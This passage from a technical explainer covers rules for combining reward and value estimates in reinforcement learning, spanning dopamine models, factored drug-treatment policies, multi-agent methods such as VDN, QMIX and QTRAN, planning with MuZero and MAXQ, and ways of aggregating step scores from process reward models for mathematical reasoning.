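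### Combining separate rewards in the brain

An animal also has to combine several rewards whose importance changes, such as food and water. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, a preprint from Oxford, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) argue that the standard account of dopamine doesn't explain how animals do this reliably. They illustrate the problem with two juices that count equally. The most of one juice is to the left, and the most of the other is to the right. The animal can get a total of at most 3.5 by going left and 4.5 by going right, but adding separately learned values gives 5 for both, so it would choose at random. Mahajan and Seymour attribute this faulty way of adding values to Russell and Zimdars, but Russell and Zimdars had warned against it.

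Sarsa would avoid the overestimation, but its values change with the animal's behaviour. In a simulation, the value of one juice deteriorated while the agent pursued the other, much as the agent in the corridor had a value of 0 for company because it always turned towards the food. When the priorities switched back, the agent had to relearn that juice's value.

Mahajan and Seymour propose that the dopamine system learns a separate value for each reward, includes a penalty for departing from a default policy, and combines the values with the formula that lies between the average and the maximum. They tested this in a simulated building with four rooms and three goals, where a different goal became important every 1,000 episodes. Their agent collected more reward than the others. When an earlier goal became important again, an agent that used a successor representation, a relative of successor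 features, took orders of magnitude more steps to reach it than their agent did. That agent's representation depended on its current policy, so the result isn't evidence against an agent that remembers a separate policy for each goal.

The proposal solves the problem of addition partly by changing the agent's goal from maximising the total reward to maximising something closer to the larger reward. At a low temperature, the agent would prefer a path with 10 units of food and no water to one with 6 units of each, which seems a poor rule for an animal that needs both. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that the objective differs from a weighted sum, and that their model can fit people's choices poorly when the task is to maximise such a sum. They also considered adding the values within the same framework, which is only approximately correct but worked better than adding values from ordinary Q-learning.

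Mahajan and Seymour don't repeat van Niekerk and colleagues' restriction to final rewards, but their theorem also needs it. The building with four rooms meets this condition because each episode ends at a goal and every step has the same small penalty. An animal that eats on its way to water doesn't meet it, because it gets a reward before the end.

Existing experiments provide little evidence about which method the brain uses, because many have only one step. With one step, there is no later action to make assumptions about, and all these learning rules reduce to the Rescorla-Wagner model. Mahajan and Seymour suggest a task with two steps and changing priorities. If an animal's value for one juice deteriorates while it pursues the other, their hypothesis is wrong, and the brain probably learns each value from its current behaviour.

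## Combining values of actions taken together

Doctors often choose the doses of several drugs together, and the robots in a team may all move at once. As with the outings, the possible combinations far outnumber the parts. Eight robots with six possible moves each have 48 individual moves in total, but 6⁸ = 1,679,616 joint moves.

Here too, an agent can learn a value for each individual action and add them up. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, studied this rule for medical treatments:

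$$Q^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{d=1}^{D}q_d(s,a_d)$$

Here s is the patient's state, **a** is the combination of D treatments, a_d is the choice for treatment d, and π is the policy the agent follows afterwards. If each of two drugs has five possible doses, the sum has 9 free numbers per state instead of 25.

Each term in the sum can depend on the whole state. If the state includes the weather, an agent can store different values for taking an umbrella on dry and rainy days, so the weather's effect on the umbrella's value causes no error. The sum can be wrong only when the agent's choices affect each other's value, as when taking a raincoat makes an umbrella less useful.

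### When the sum is exact

Tang and colleagues proved that the sum is exact if the state has a separate aspect for each action and three conditions hold:

- Each aspect changes independently of the others, depending only on its own previous condition and its own action.
- The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one aspect and its action.
- The policy chooses each action independently, looking only at that action's aspect.

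The agent doesn't need to know what the aspects are, as long as they exist.

Whether the values of actions taken together add up can depend on the policy the agent follows afterward. Suppose an agent has two errands, each worth 1, and can do both on the same day. The discount factor is 0.9 per day. If its policy is to do every unfinished errand the next day, doing neither today is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, doing one is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and doing both is worth 2. The gains add up because each errand is worth 0.1 more today than tomorrow, whether or not the agent also does the other one today.

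Now suppose the agent never starts an errand on its own, but after finishing one, it always does the other the next day. Doing neither today is worth 0, doing one is still worth 1.9, and doing both is worth 2. Adding the values of the two single errands would give 3.8 for doing both. The errands and their rewards are the same as before, but whether the agent will do one errand now depends on whether it has done the other.

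Tang and colleagues suspect that none of the three conditions can be relaxed in general, but they found cases in which the sum is exact even though all three fail. For example, the policy doesn't matter if the agent cares only about the immediate reward. They also derived a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient for an exact sum, but checking it requires knowing exactly how the environment works.

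### Errors from an interaction

Suppose drug A and drug B are each worth 1 alone, no treatment is worth 0, and both together are worth 2 + β, where β is the interaction. If all four options are equally common in the data and β is positive, the additive model with the smallest squared error underestimates no treatment and the combination by β/4 each, and overestimates each drug alone by β/4. If β is negative, the errors reverse.

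| Treatment | β = 2: true (fitted) | β = −1.5: true (fitted) | β = −3: true (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (0.375) | 0 (0.75) |
| A alone | 1 (1.5) | 1 (0.625) | 1 (0.25) |
| B alone | 1 (1.5) | 1 (0.625) | 1 (0.25) |
| Both | 4 (3.5) | 0.5 (0.875) | −1 (−0.25) |

When the drugs reinforce each other (β = 2), the fitted values are wrong but the agent still makes the best choice. When β is −1.5, it gives both drugs although one would be better. When β is −3, it gives neither, because the bad results of the combination have lowered the fitted value of each drug.

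Tang and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when doctors expect treatments to work by separate mechanisms or to reinforce each other. For example, doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raise blood pressure with fluids, which return more blood to the heart, and with vasopressors, which stimulate the heart and tighten the blood vessels. The sum is unsuitable for two drugs that each raise blood pressure alone but lower it when combined. If doctors know about such an interaction, the agent can store an extra value for that pair.

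Small interactions between actions can also add up over a long treatment. If the reward at each step differs from a sum of separate terms for each action by at most ε, and the state changes as the theorem requires, an agent that plans with the additive approximation loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 200ε. Tang and colleagues describe their bounds as loose, so the real loss may be much smaller.

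### Tests on sepsis treatment

Tang and colleagues tested the sum in a sepsis simulator with three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation), each of which could be on or off. The reward was +1 if the patient survived and −1 if the patient died. The simulator did not fully meet the conditions for an exact sum, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure.

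The agents learned only from recorded treatments. When those treatments were random, the additive agent did better than an agent with a separate value for each of the eight combinations if there were fewer than about 5,000 simulated patients. With much more data, the other agent did better, because more data reduces random error but not the error from leaving out an interaction.

The additive agent's advantage was clearest when the data never included the best combination. The other agent, which could not generalise from other combinations, did relatively badly even with many patients.

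They also used the records of 19,287 intensive-care patients, with five levels each of fluids and vasopressors. A reward of 100 meant the patient survived 48 hours. They estimated a value of 91.6 for the additive agent's policy, with a standard error of 2.1, and 90.3 for the doctors' decisions. The additive agent's policy also had a higher estimated value than that of an agent that treated each combination separately.

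This is weak evidence that the policy would save lives. The difference from the doctors is smaller than the standard error, and nobody treated patients according to the policy. The researchers estimated its value by giving more weight to patients whose doctors made similar decisions, which left the equivalent of only about 178 patients. The agents' fluid recommendations may be more informative. The agent without the sum almost never recommended more than 500 millilitres, whereas the additive agent and the doctors did so more often. Doctors typically give these larger amounts to critically ill patients, who were rarer and more varied in the data.

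### Values for the members of a team

Each robot in a team may see only its own surroundings and have to choose without consulting the others. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, known as VDN, that adds together one value for each team member. Each value depends only on what that member has observed and done.

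The team gets a single reward, and training uses the error in the sum of the members' values to correct each member's values, much like the shared error in the Rescorla-Wagner model. After training, each member can choose the action with its own highest value, which also maximises the sum because improving one term leaves the others unchanged. For the eight robots, finding the best joint move takes 48 values instead of 1.7 million.

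Sunehag and colleagues tested this in mazes with two players. VDN did much better than separate learners that each tried to predict the team's reward. It also did better than a single learner that controlled both players, which sometimes left one of them idle. The researchers compare the idle player to the weaker of two players on a football team that gets a reward for each goal. The weaker player's shots usually have worse results than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

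#### Increasing functions

Team members can choose their actions separately even when their values aren't combined by addition. Suppose two robots get 10 for lifting a table together and 0 otherwise. No sum of separate values for each robot's action fits these rewards exactly. But if each robot assigns 10 to lifting and 0 to waiting, the minimum of their two values equals the reward for every combination of actions, and each robot makes the right choice by itself.

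*QMIX* (2018) introduced a method that can learn many rules of this kind. In the notation of *Weighted QMIX* (2020), the total is

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{u})=f_s\bigl(Q_1(s,u_1),\ldots,Q_n(s,u_n)\bigr),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

where u_i is member i's action. The function f_s can differ from state to state, but raising one member's value must never lower the total. A neural network with no negative weights computes f_s, which guarantees this property. The members need this network only during training.

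*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods in battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controlled one unit. QMIX learned faster than VDN and achieved better results, particularly in the harder battles and those with different types of units. It did well consistently only when it had both the information about the state and the flexible combining function.

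The restriction on f_s means that each member must rank its own actions in the same order whatever the others do. This is preferential independence for single parts, so QMIX can't represent a choice like the one in the umbrella example if one member controls the umbrella and another decides whether to go outside.

#### Matching individual and joint choices

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, stated what the members' values must achieve if each member is to choose by itself:

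$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}}Q(\mathbf{u})=\Bigl(\arg\max_{u_1}Q_1(u_1),\;\ldots,\;\arg\max_{u_n}Q_n(u_n)\Bigr)$$

The Individual-Global-Max condition requires each team member's best action to be its part of the best joint action. Adding the members' values, or combining them with another increasing function, guarantees this, but the condition can also hold for other combinations.

If every member sees the whole situation and there is only one best joint action, suitable values always exist, because each member can be given a value of 1 for its part of that action and 0 for everything else. The difficulty is learning such values without already knowing the best joint action. If the members see different things, suitable values may not exist, because one member's best action may depend on something that only another can see.

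### A game in which the sum picks the wrong action

Son and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game for two players, who each choose A, B or C at the same time and receive a joint reward:

| | Other player: A | Other player: B | Other player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is 8, when both players choose A. But if the other player chooses at random, A is worth (8 − 12 − 12) ÷ 3 = −5.33 on average, while B and C are each worth (−12 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = −4. So a player that learns only the average reward of each action will avoid A.

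A sum has the same problem. If all nine combinations are equally common, the best additive fit for each combination is its row average plus its column average, minus the average of the whole table (−4.44). This gives −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22 when both players choose A, and −3.56 when neither player chooses A.

Son and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and their own method, QTRAN, on 20,000 rounds of random play. The table shows the fitted values for each type of combination, rounded to two decimals. For QTRAN, it shows the sum of the two players' values.

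| Combination | Reward | Exact additive fit | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 | −8.08 | 8.00 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 | 1.92 to 6.13 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.23 |

With VDN and QMIX, both players avoid A and get 0. Only QTRAN's players choose A and get 8.

#### How the other player's habits matter

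Whether VDN makes this mistake depends on how often the players try A. If the other player chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 on average, and B is worth −12p. A is better when p is greater than 3/8. Random play gives p = 1/3, slightly below that threshold. If both players independently chose A 40 percent of the time during training, A would be worth −4 and B −4.8, and a sum fitted to those rounds would lead both players to choose A.

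The sum would still predict most rewards badly, but the players would earn 8 instead of 0. An action's learned value depends on what the other players did during training, just as the umbrella's average value depended on the climate.

#### Why QMIX failed

Son and colleagues attribute QMIX's failure to its restriction to increasing functions. This restriction rules out an exact fit, because A is better than B if the other player chooses A and worse otherwise, but it doesn't force QMIX to make the wrong choice.

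An increasing function could assign 8 when both players choose A and −6 to every other combination, for a total squared error of 288. QMIX learned something close to a function that assigns −8 to every combination with A and 0 to the rest, for a total squared error of 320. QMIX could therefore have fitted the rewards better and also chosen correctly. Training may have ranked A below B because A looks worse when the other player chooses at random, after which small adjustments could no longer reverse the order.

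#### How QTRAN finds the best choice

QTRAN learns the joint value Q(**u**) separately and without restrictions. It then trains the players' individual values to satisfy

$$\sum_i Q_i(u_i)-Q(\mathbf{u})\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{if every player chooses its own best action}\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This formula applies when the players see the whole situation. Otherwise, it has an extra term that doesn't depend on their actions. The sum must be correct for the joint action the players will choose, but it may be too high, though not too low, for any other. No other joint action can then be better than the chosen one. Another action's true value is at most its sum, and that sum is at most the chosen action's sum, which equals the chosen action's true value.

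The individual values can therefore be useless for other purposes. QTRAN's sum for one player choosing A and the other B is as high as 6.13, although the real reward is −12. If one player could no longer choose A, the other would still prefer A, and the team would get −12 instead of 0. To avoid this, the players would have to use the joint value or learn new individual values.

Son and colleagues also tested the methods in a hunting game. The team earned a reward of 1 when at least two hunters caught the prey together, but received a penalty of up to 1.5 when a hunter caught it alone. QTRAN's advantage over VDN and QMIX increased as the penalty grew. With four hunters and the larger penalties, hunters trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

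QTRAN has done less well in harder games. Rashid and colleagues report that it performed poorly in the StarCraft battles, because solving its constraints exactly takes too much computation and the approximation is hard to train. Son and colleagues aimed to cover every task in which separate choices can be optimal, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that their proofs don't establish that QTRAN can represent all of them. The paper adds that newer methods often do better.

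### Coordination graphs

A team can also store values for selected pairs of actions. A coordination graph, which Carlos Guestrin and colleagues introduced in 2002, connects the members whose actions affect each other's value. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the formula as

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_i f_i(s,a_i)+\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}f_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)$$

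where E is the set of connected pairs. This is a sum over overlapping groups of one or two parts. In the game with A, B and C, one connection between the two players is enough to store all nine rewards exactly. For eight robots with six moves each, there are 28 pairs with 36 combinations each, so storing every pair takes 1,008 values per state in addition to the 48 for single moves.

#### Finding the best joint action

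The members can no longer choose separately, because the best action for one may depend on what another does. They can still avoid checking every combination of actions by passing messages along the connections.

Suppose three robots stand in a line and each can choose A or B. The first two together earn 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The last two together earn 6 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. The first robot tells the middle one that their pair can earn at most 8 if the middle robot chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The third robot reports the same maximums for its pair, which are 0 for A and 6 for B. The middle robot adds these numbers, gets 8 for A and 6 for B, and chooses A. The first robot then chooses A too, and the third can choose either.

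With eight robots in a line and six moves each, this method checks only 36 pairs of moves for each of the seven connections, or 252 in total. In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) show that the number of steps for any graph is proportional to km(n + m)|E|, where k is the number of rounds of messages, n the number of agents, m the number of actions per agent and |E| the number of connections. Checking every joint action takes mⁿ steps.

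The messages are certain to settle on the best joint action only if the graph has no loops. In a loop, a robot's message can travel back to that robot, so the robots may count the same reward more than once. Subtracting the average from each message often makes the messages settle anyway, but the resulting joint action may not be the best one.

#### Learning the pair values

A team also has to learn the pair values, even though it may rarely try some pairs of actions. Böhmer and colleagues use the same neural network for every pair, so experience with one pair helps the network estimate the values of others. Their method was the only one that solved the harder versions of their hunting tasks, and it did better than QMIX in some StarCraft battles.

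Their explanation resembles the game with A, B and C. A hunter that attacks alone is likely to be injured, so while the other hunters still act at random, a method that values each hunter's action separately learns that attacking is bad. A pair value can record that attacking together is good.

Someone usually has to decide in advance which agents to connect in a coordination graph. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that instead learns how strongly to connect them from what they observe. The method then passes the information through another network, which can produce values or actions without explicitly searching for the best combination.

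### Combinations missing from the data

A robot team can try a new combination of actions in a simulator and correct its estimate, but an agent that learns from hospital records can't test combinations this way. *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2026) warns that such an agent extrapolates the values of missing actions without evidence, and overestimates them because it chooses the highest estimate.

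Suppose ten missing combinations are each worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 7, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is 7 unless all ten are 3, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. An additive model makes fewer independent errors, but each one affects many combinations. If its value for a high dose of one drug is 2 too high, that error adds 2 to its estimate for every combination that includes that dose.

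One precaution is to use the sum only for combinations that doctors have tried. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) does this for ventilator settings. Its agent adds one value per setting to estimate the values of 1,870 combinations, many of which may be rare in the records, and chooses only among combinations that occur in the data. This avoids untested and possibly dangerous combinations, but also rules out any better combination that no doctor has tried. In Tang and colleagues' simulator, the sum was most useful when the best combination was missing from the data, but for the hospital records they also kept their agent from choosing rare combinations.

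Even for familiar combinations, the estimated values of single treatments may be wrong because of how doctors chose the treatments. If doctors gave vasopressors mainly to patients who looked very ill, and the records don't show how ill they looked, the drugs will seem more harmful than they are. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses causal statistics to work out when separately estimated action values are right on average. It assumes that the data include everything that affected both the choice of action and its result, but this doesn't rule out interactions between treatments. The paper's method needed less data than the best existing methods in simulated control tasks and on real sepsis records.

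## Combining scores along a sequence of steps

Robots in a team combine values for a single moment. When the steps of a plan follow one another, the right rule depends on whether the agent has stored rewards or values. Suppose a walk passes three viewpoints, each with a reward of 1. The walk is worth the sum of these rewards, 3. Each value, however, already includes the later rewards. Without discounting, the values before the three viewpoints are 3, 2 and 1, so adding them counts the later rewards more than once and gives 6.

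The reward at step t is part of t of these values, so adding the values gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}V(s_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}t\,r_t$$

An agent that adds values therefore favours late rewards. Suppose another walk starts with a view worth 4 and has no rewards afterwards, so its values are 4, 0 and 0. The agent would choose the first walk, whose values sum to 6, although the second is worth more. If the agent has stored only values, it can recover the rewards by subtracting the next value from each value (3 − 2, 2 − 1 and 1 − 0).

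### Simulating the first steps and looking up the rest

An agent with a model of its surroundings can predict the reward of each step in a new plan. If it stops simulating after n steps, it adds the stored value of the state it has reached:

$$V_{\text{plan}}=r_1+\gamma r_2+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}r_n+\gamma^{n}V(s_n)$$

Suppose someone who has just moved house wants to reach a familiar café by a new route, a walk followed by a bus ride, each with a reward of −1. Arriving at the café has a stored value of 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plan is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 6 = 2.96. The person can calculate this without ever having taken the route, because they need a stored value only for the café.

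Momennejad (2024), in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, contrasts agents that only look up values with agents that work them out from a model. The second kind stores the reward for each action and the probability p of each next state, and finds the best plan by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Bigr]$$

This is the planning formula for one step, with an average over the states that might follow and a choice of the best action.

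An agent that simulates more steps relies less on stored values and more on its model. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 2 in the stored value changes the plan's value by 1.62 after two simulated steps but by only 0.70 after ten. But if the model has a 5 percent chance of getting each step wrong, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time.

#### MuZero

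MuZero, a program that Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019, applies the planning formula many times before each move. Its neural network turns the current position into an internal state. For any action, the network predicts the reward and the next internal state. It also estimates the value of each state it reaches and which actions are promising there.

Each simulation follows a path through the actions considered so far, preferring those that look good or that the program has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new state, the program calculates a total for each action on the path by adding the rewards from that action onwards to the discounted value of the new state. An action's value is the average of its totals over all the simulations that included it. If three simulations gave totals of 2, 6 and 7, the action's value is 5. Later simulations mostly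 follow the better continuations, so the average moves towards the total that good play would bring.

MuZero played Go, chess and shogi about as well as its predecessor, AlphaZero, whose designers had programmed the games' rules into its simulations. In these games, the only reward comes at the end, so if a simulation stops earlier, its total comes entirely from the network's value for the last state. MuZero has no explicit rule for combining the values of pieces on the board, so the network has to value each position as a whole, including positions it was not trained on.

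An agent with a learned model may still adapt poorly to changes. Momennejad mentions evidence that agents that use deep neural networks as models fail flexibility tests that agents with simple tables pass.

#### Jumping over steps

An agent can also avoid simulating every step. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, works like successor features, except that the agent records its expected visits to each state instead of amounts of food or company. If T contains the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under the agent's usual policy, the stored table is

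$$M=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tT^t=(I-\gamma T)^{-1},\qquad V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the agent always goes from home to the street and then to the café, where the outing ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entries for home are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If being in these places brings rewards of 0, −1 and 6, home is worth −0.9 + 4.86 = 3.96. Here it is correct to add over places, because each number in the sum is a reward, multiplied by how often the agent expects to collect it.

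Momennejad argues that the brain stores such predictions at several time scales. Someone planning a trip overseas can think about the ticket and the hotel without deciding which socks to pack. In brain-imaging studies, regions further forward in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex seem to represent longer time scales. Predictions at these longer scales would let people evaluate a plan from a few large steps, although imaging alone cannot show that they calculate its value this way.

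### Reusing the values of subtasks

A large step may be a task in itself, such as collecting a friend on the way to the café. In the late 1990s, Thomas Dietterich developed MAXQ, a method that divides the value of such a step into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a)$$

Here i is the larger task, a is the subtask that the agent starts in state s, and V(a, s) is the reward it expects during the subtask. C is the discounted reward it expects afterwards, while completing the larger task.

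Suppose the friend lives three streets away and walking each street gives a reward of −1, so collecting the friend is worth −3. The walk to the café then gives −2, and the coffee and company give 9, so the rest of the outing is worth 7. Without discounting, the whole outing is worth −3 + 7 = 4. If going to the cinema after collecting the friend is worth 10, the agent can reuse the −3 and value that plan at 7. If roadworks then add two streets to the walk to the friend's home, the agent only has to change the stored −3 to −5, which lowers the value of both plans by 2.

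MAXQ divides the subtask's value of −3 in the same way, into −1 for the first street and −2 for completing the subtask after that. The outing is therefore worth −1 − 2 + 7 = 4, and the agent counts every reward once.

The agent can still choose badly if it learns the best way to do each subtask without considering what comes next. Suppose it could collect the friend at the back gate instead, for a reward of −4, which would leave the two of them right outside the café. The outing would then be worth −4 + 9 = 5. An agent that maximizes only the subtask's own reward would use the front gate, because −3 is better than −4. Dietterich called a solution recursively optimal if every subtask is done as well as possible given how the subtasks below it are done. Such a solution can be worse than the best one possible with the same division into subtasks.

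### What a model replaces

A model can account for interactions that a sum of stored values would miss. Someone who knows what umbrellas do can predict that an umbrella will keep them dry on a rainy outing, so they do not need a stored value for rain and umbrella together.

They still need a combining rule to turn the coffee and the company into one reward, or to value an unfamiliar final state, such as arriving at a party full of strangers. Simulation therefore helps most when new plans lead to familiar outcomes.

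#### Maps of new places

Jacob Bakermans, Timothy Behrens and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus combines memories into a map before an animal chooses what to do. Some neurons in and around this region fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object or a wall. In their theory, a memory of a location combines several of these distances and directions, such as food three steps east and a wall one step north.

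An animal in a new room can build a map from these familiar elements. If it has learned in other rooms how to move when food and walls are in certain directions, it can apply that knowledge without first learning the value of each location. In simulations, agents with such maps chose the best actions in new environments without further learning.

The researchers also predicted that replay, in which the hippocampus briefly reactivates sequences of places, would extend the map to locations far from a newly found landmark. In recordings from two datasets, replay that began at the landmark created or strengthened neural responses to remote places. When the landmark moved, a new response appeared at the same distance and direction from it as before.

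In this variant, the animal combines elements of a map instead of values. Adding a value for the food to one for the wall would not produce a detour, so the animal has to know how to move when food is behind a wall. But it can use what it learns about such detours in every room, whereas a stored value for a location applies only in that location's room.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Large language models often solve difficult problems by reasoning in written steps, and an error in one step can make the later steps wrong. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the complete solution. In a common test called best-of-N, a language model writes N solutions and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Because a PRM gives each solution several scores, it needs a rule for combining them into one.

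Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained such a model for mathematics. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used these labels only up to the first mistake. The training set contained about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The PRM learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score the solution.

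Multiplying the scores suits these labels because they stop at the first mistake, so the model learns roughly how likely each step is to be correct if the earlier ones are. As in the example of the café and the friend, multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that every step is correct, even if errors in different steps are related.

Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also did better in smaller experiments with matched data, where the large PRM provided the labels instead of people. These results don't show that multiplying step scores is the best rule. According to *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*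 (2024), Lightman and colleagues got comparable results using the lowest step score.

### A long solution and a short one

The rules can disagree when solutions have different lengths. Suppose one solution has ten steps, each scored 0.9, and another has two steps, each scored 0.7.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.9 | Two steps at 0.7 | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.35 | 0.49 | short |
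| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.7 | long |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.7 | long |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.7 | long |

Multiplying the step scores is right if errors occur independently at each step. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that, with a constant error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. If each step has a 10 percent chance of error, a ten-step solution is error-free only 35 percent of the time.

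Taking the lowest step score is right if all the doubts have the same cause. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the language model misread the problem. If it did, every step is wrong, and if it didn't, every step is right. The whole solution then has a 90 percent chance of being correct, and multiplying the scores would count the same doubt ten times.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct regardless of the others, the scores alone set only these limits:

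$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_t(1-p_t)\Bigr)\le P(\text{all correct})\le\min_t p_t$$

The probability of being correct is between 0 and 0.9 for the long solution and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the short one. We cannot tell which solution is more likely to be correct without knowing how the errors in their steps are related.

Averaging the scores is hard to defend when every step in a chain of reasoning matters. Nine steps at 1 and one step at 0.1 average 0.91, so this rule would rank a solution with a probable error above one with ten steps at 0.9. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, mainly uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. This gives 0.79 for the solution with the probable error and 0.9 for the other. The geometric mean also removes the product's penalty for length, but that penalty is correct when each extra step adds a risk of error.

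*Grounding the Score* also tests a rule that rewards streaks. Each correct step adds the length of the current run of correct steps, and each incorrect step subtracts 1. Before rescaling, a five-step solution with an error in the third step scores 1 + 2 − 1 + 1 + 2 = 5, and one with an error in the last step scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 − 1 = 9. The solution with the later error therefore scores higher, even if both lead to a wrong answer.

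### Correctness and the chance of success

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labels with automatic ones. A language model writes several continuations from each step of a solution. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

Training with these scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on school mathematics problems and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on a harder set. Using the scores to choose among several solutions raised these figures to 89.1 and 43.5 percent. *Math-Shepherd* scored each solution by its lowest step score.

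A score learned from soft labels is a forecast of success, so combining such scores needs a different rule from the product or the minimum. Suppose solution A gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1 after its three steps, and solution B gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. If these forecasts are accurate, the last scores mean that A is certainly correct and B has a 60 percent chance of being correct. But the product is 0.25 for A and 0.38 for B, and the minimum is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so both rules select B. If the same numbers were the chances that each step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product would be the chance that the whole solution is correct, and B would be the better choice.

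The last forecast already takes all the earlier steps into account. An agent can instead calculate what each step contributed, which is the change in the forecast. If V₀ is the chance of success before the first step, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(V_t-V_{t-1})=V_n-V_0$$

All solutions to the same problem start from the same V₀, so ranking them by the sum of the changes gives the same order as ranking them by the last score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses these changes to find errors, comparing each one (the score at the end of the current step minus the score at the end of the previous step) with a threshold.

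The table shows which rule fits each meaning of a step score.

| What the score measures | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chance that the step is correct, given that the earlier steps are | product |
| Chance that the step is correct, when all doubts have one cause | minimum |
| Chance that the complete solution will succeed | last step |
| Change in the chance of success | sum |
| Reward collected during the step | sum |

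*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a formula that adds the step scores, each defined as the probability of a correct final answer. A discount factor below 1 gives later steps more weight. Without discounting, a solution with ten steps scored at 0.5 would total 5, and a certainly correct solution with three steps scored at 1 would total 3. With a discount factor of 0.5, the totals are 1.00 and 1.75, because most of the weight is on the last few steps.

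#### Errors in the automatic labels

Continuations are also a rough way to find out whether a step is correct. If the language model has a 30 percent chance of reaching the right answer after a correct step, all eight continuations will fail for about 6 percent of such steps, which will then get a hard label of 0. If the model has a 10 percent chance of reaching the right answer despite a wrong step, at least one of eight continuations will succeed for 57 percent of such steps, which will then count as correct.

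Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that PRMs trained on labels from continuations were poor at finding errors. They tested three PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5 out of 100. The one trained on a language model's judgements of 860,000 samples scored 46.5, and the one trained on continuations from the same 860,000 samples scored 40.1.

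The order was reversed in best-of-8 selection, where the scores were 64.9 for human labels, 65.3 for the language model's judgements and 65.9 for continuations. The differences are small, but they make sense if training on continuations makes a PRM predict the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models often reach correct answers through faulty steps. A PRM that gives such steps low scores can do worse in best-of-N, which checks only the answer.

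They trained their own PRMs on samples where the continuations and a language model's judgement located the error in the same place. Only about 40 percent of the samples passed this filter in an earlier test. The smaller of the two PRMs scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-8.

### Which rule works best in tests

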